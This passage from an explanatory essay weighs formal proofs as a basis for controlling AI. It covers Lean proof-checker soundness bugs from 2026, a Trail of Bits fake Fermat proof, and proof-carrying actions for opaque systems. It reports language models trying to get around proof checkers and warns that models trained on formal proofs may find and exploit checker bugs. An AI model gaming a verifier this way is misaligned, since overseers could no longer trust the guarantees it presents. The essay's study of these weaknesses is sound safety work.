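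World models raise this difficulty on a much larger scale. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the state of AI to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% a decade. The comparison supports using mathematical models, but unlike a bridge, a capable AI with harmful aims might search for the situations its engineers left out.

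Tegmark and Omohundro still call proof the only path to controllable AI. They argue that a computer has a finite number of states, so any safety property that always holds must have a proof, and if no proof exists, the property can be violated. This is correct in principle, but the shortest proof may amount to checking every input, which is seldom practical. When a proof is missing, often nobody has found one yet, even though one exists. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes researchers who expect this to be usual for very complex systems. As with Rice's theorem, auditors can refuse every system that lacks a proof, but they may then have to refuse every useful one.

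### Auditing the checker

Proof checkers also need auditing, and Lean's checker failed twice in July 2026. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a bug that a researcher found, with the help of an AI model, in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks each proof step. A malicious program running alongside the kernel could exploit the bug to get any false theorem accepted, though Lean's recommended method for checking untrusted proofs was safe.

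The second bug was worse, and this time the recommended method did not protect against it, as Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which is about sequences of whole numbers. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after another researcher reported the cause. An independent checker called nanoda did not have the bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug in Lean and an unrelated one in nanoda. A second checker is therefore less help against an attacker who knows the bugs in both.

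A false proof can also pass because people don't check what it assumes. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. Given an impossibly distant starting position, the function returned an empty text according to Lean's definition, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to write a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Lean displayed with its usual check marks. The trick worked only because the proof also assumed that Lean's compiler was correct, and this was listed as a fourth assumption alongside Lean's three standard ones. Anthropic's long proof uses only the standard three.

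People found and reported these bugs, but an AI trained to satisfy a proof checker might find one and exploit it. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a bet in which one party expects this to happen, because companies have strong reasons to train models on formal proofs and such training regularly produces models that cheat. Bursuc and colleagues had already seen language models try to get around the checker, and they added tests to catch such attempts.

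Still, a checker is a much better target for an audit than a large program. It is small and changes slowly, and many people have a reason to attack it. After fixing a bug, its developers can recheck old proofs, which takes little more than computer time. An auditor who finds a flaw in one extracted program learns much less about the next one.

### What a narrow guarantee is worth

Some useful properties avoid most of these difficulties. The specification "This program never contacts a network" is short and fairly clear. A program reaches the network through requests to the operating system, so a proof has to show that no path through the code makes such a request. A restricted language can make this much easier to prove by leaving out the instructions that make them.

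With that guarantee, a backdoor could not send out stolen passwords or receive orders, whatever triggered it. The guarantee would not cover every attack. The code hidden in event-stream altered another app, which then stole the keys, so the specification would also have to forbid writing to other programs' files. A memory error in the software that runs the program, like the one in Lean's runtime, could also break the guarantee even if the proof is correct.

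An AI system with such a guarantee could still give its user harmful advice. The proof would limit what the system can do directly, but its answers would need auditing by other means.

Tegmark and Omohundro also describe a version that needs no readable model. An AI that nobody understands would have to attach a proof to each action it proposed, and a trusted device would carry out the action only if the proof was valid. A drone, for example, might have to prove that its route stayed out of closed airspace. Because the proof would concern the route, nobody would need to read the program that chose it. The device could enforce only the rules that someone had managed to write down, and it would depend on the accuracy of its map and sensors.
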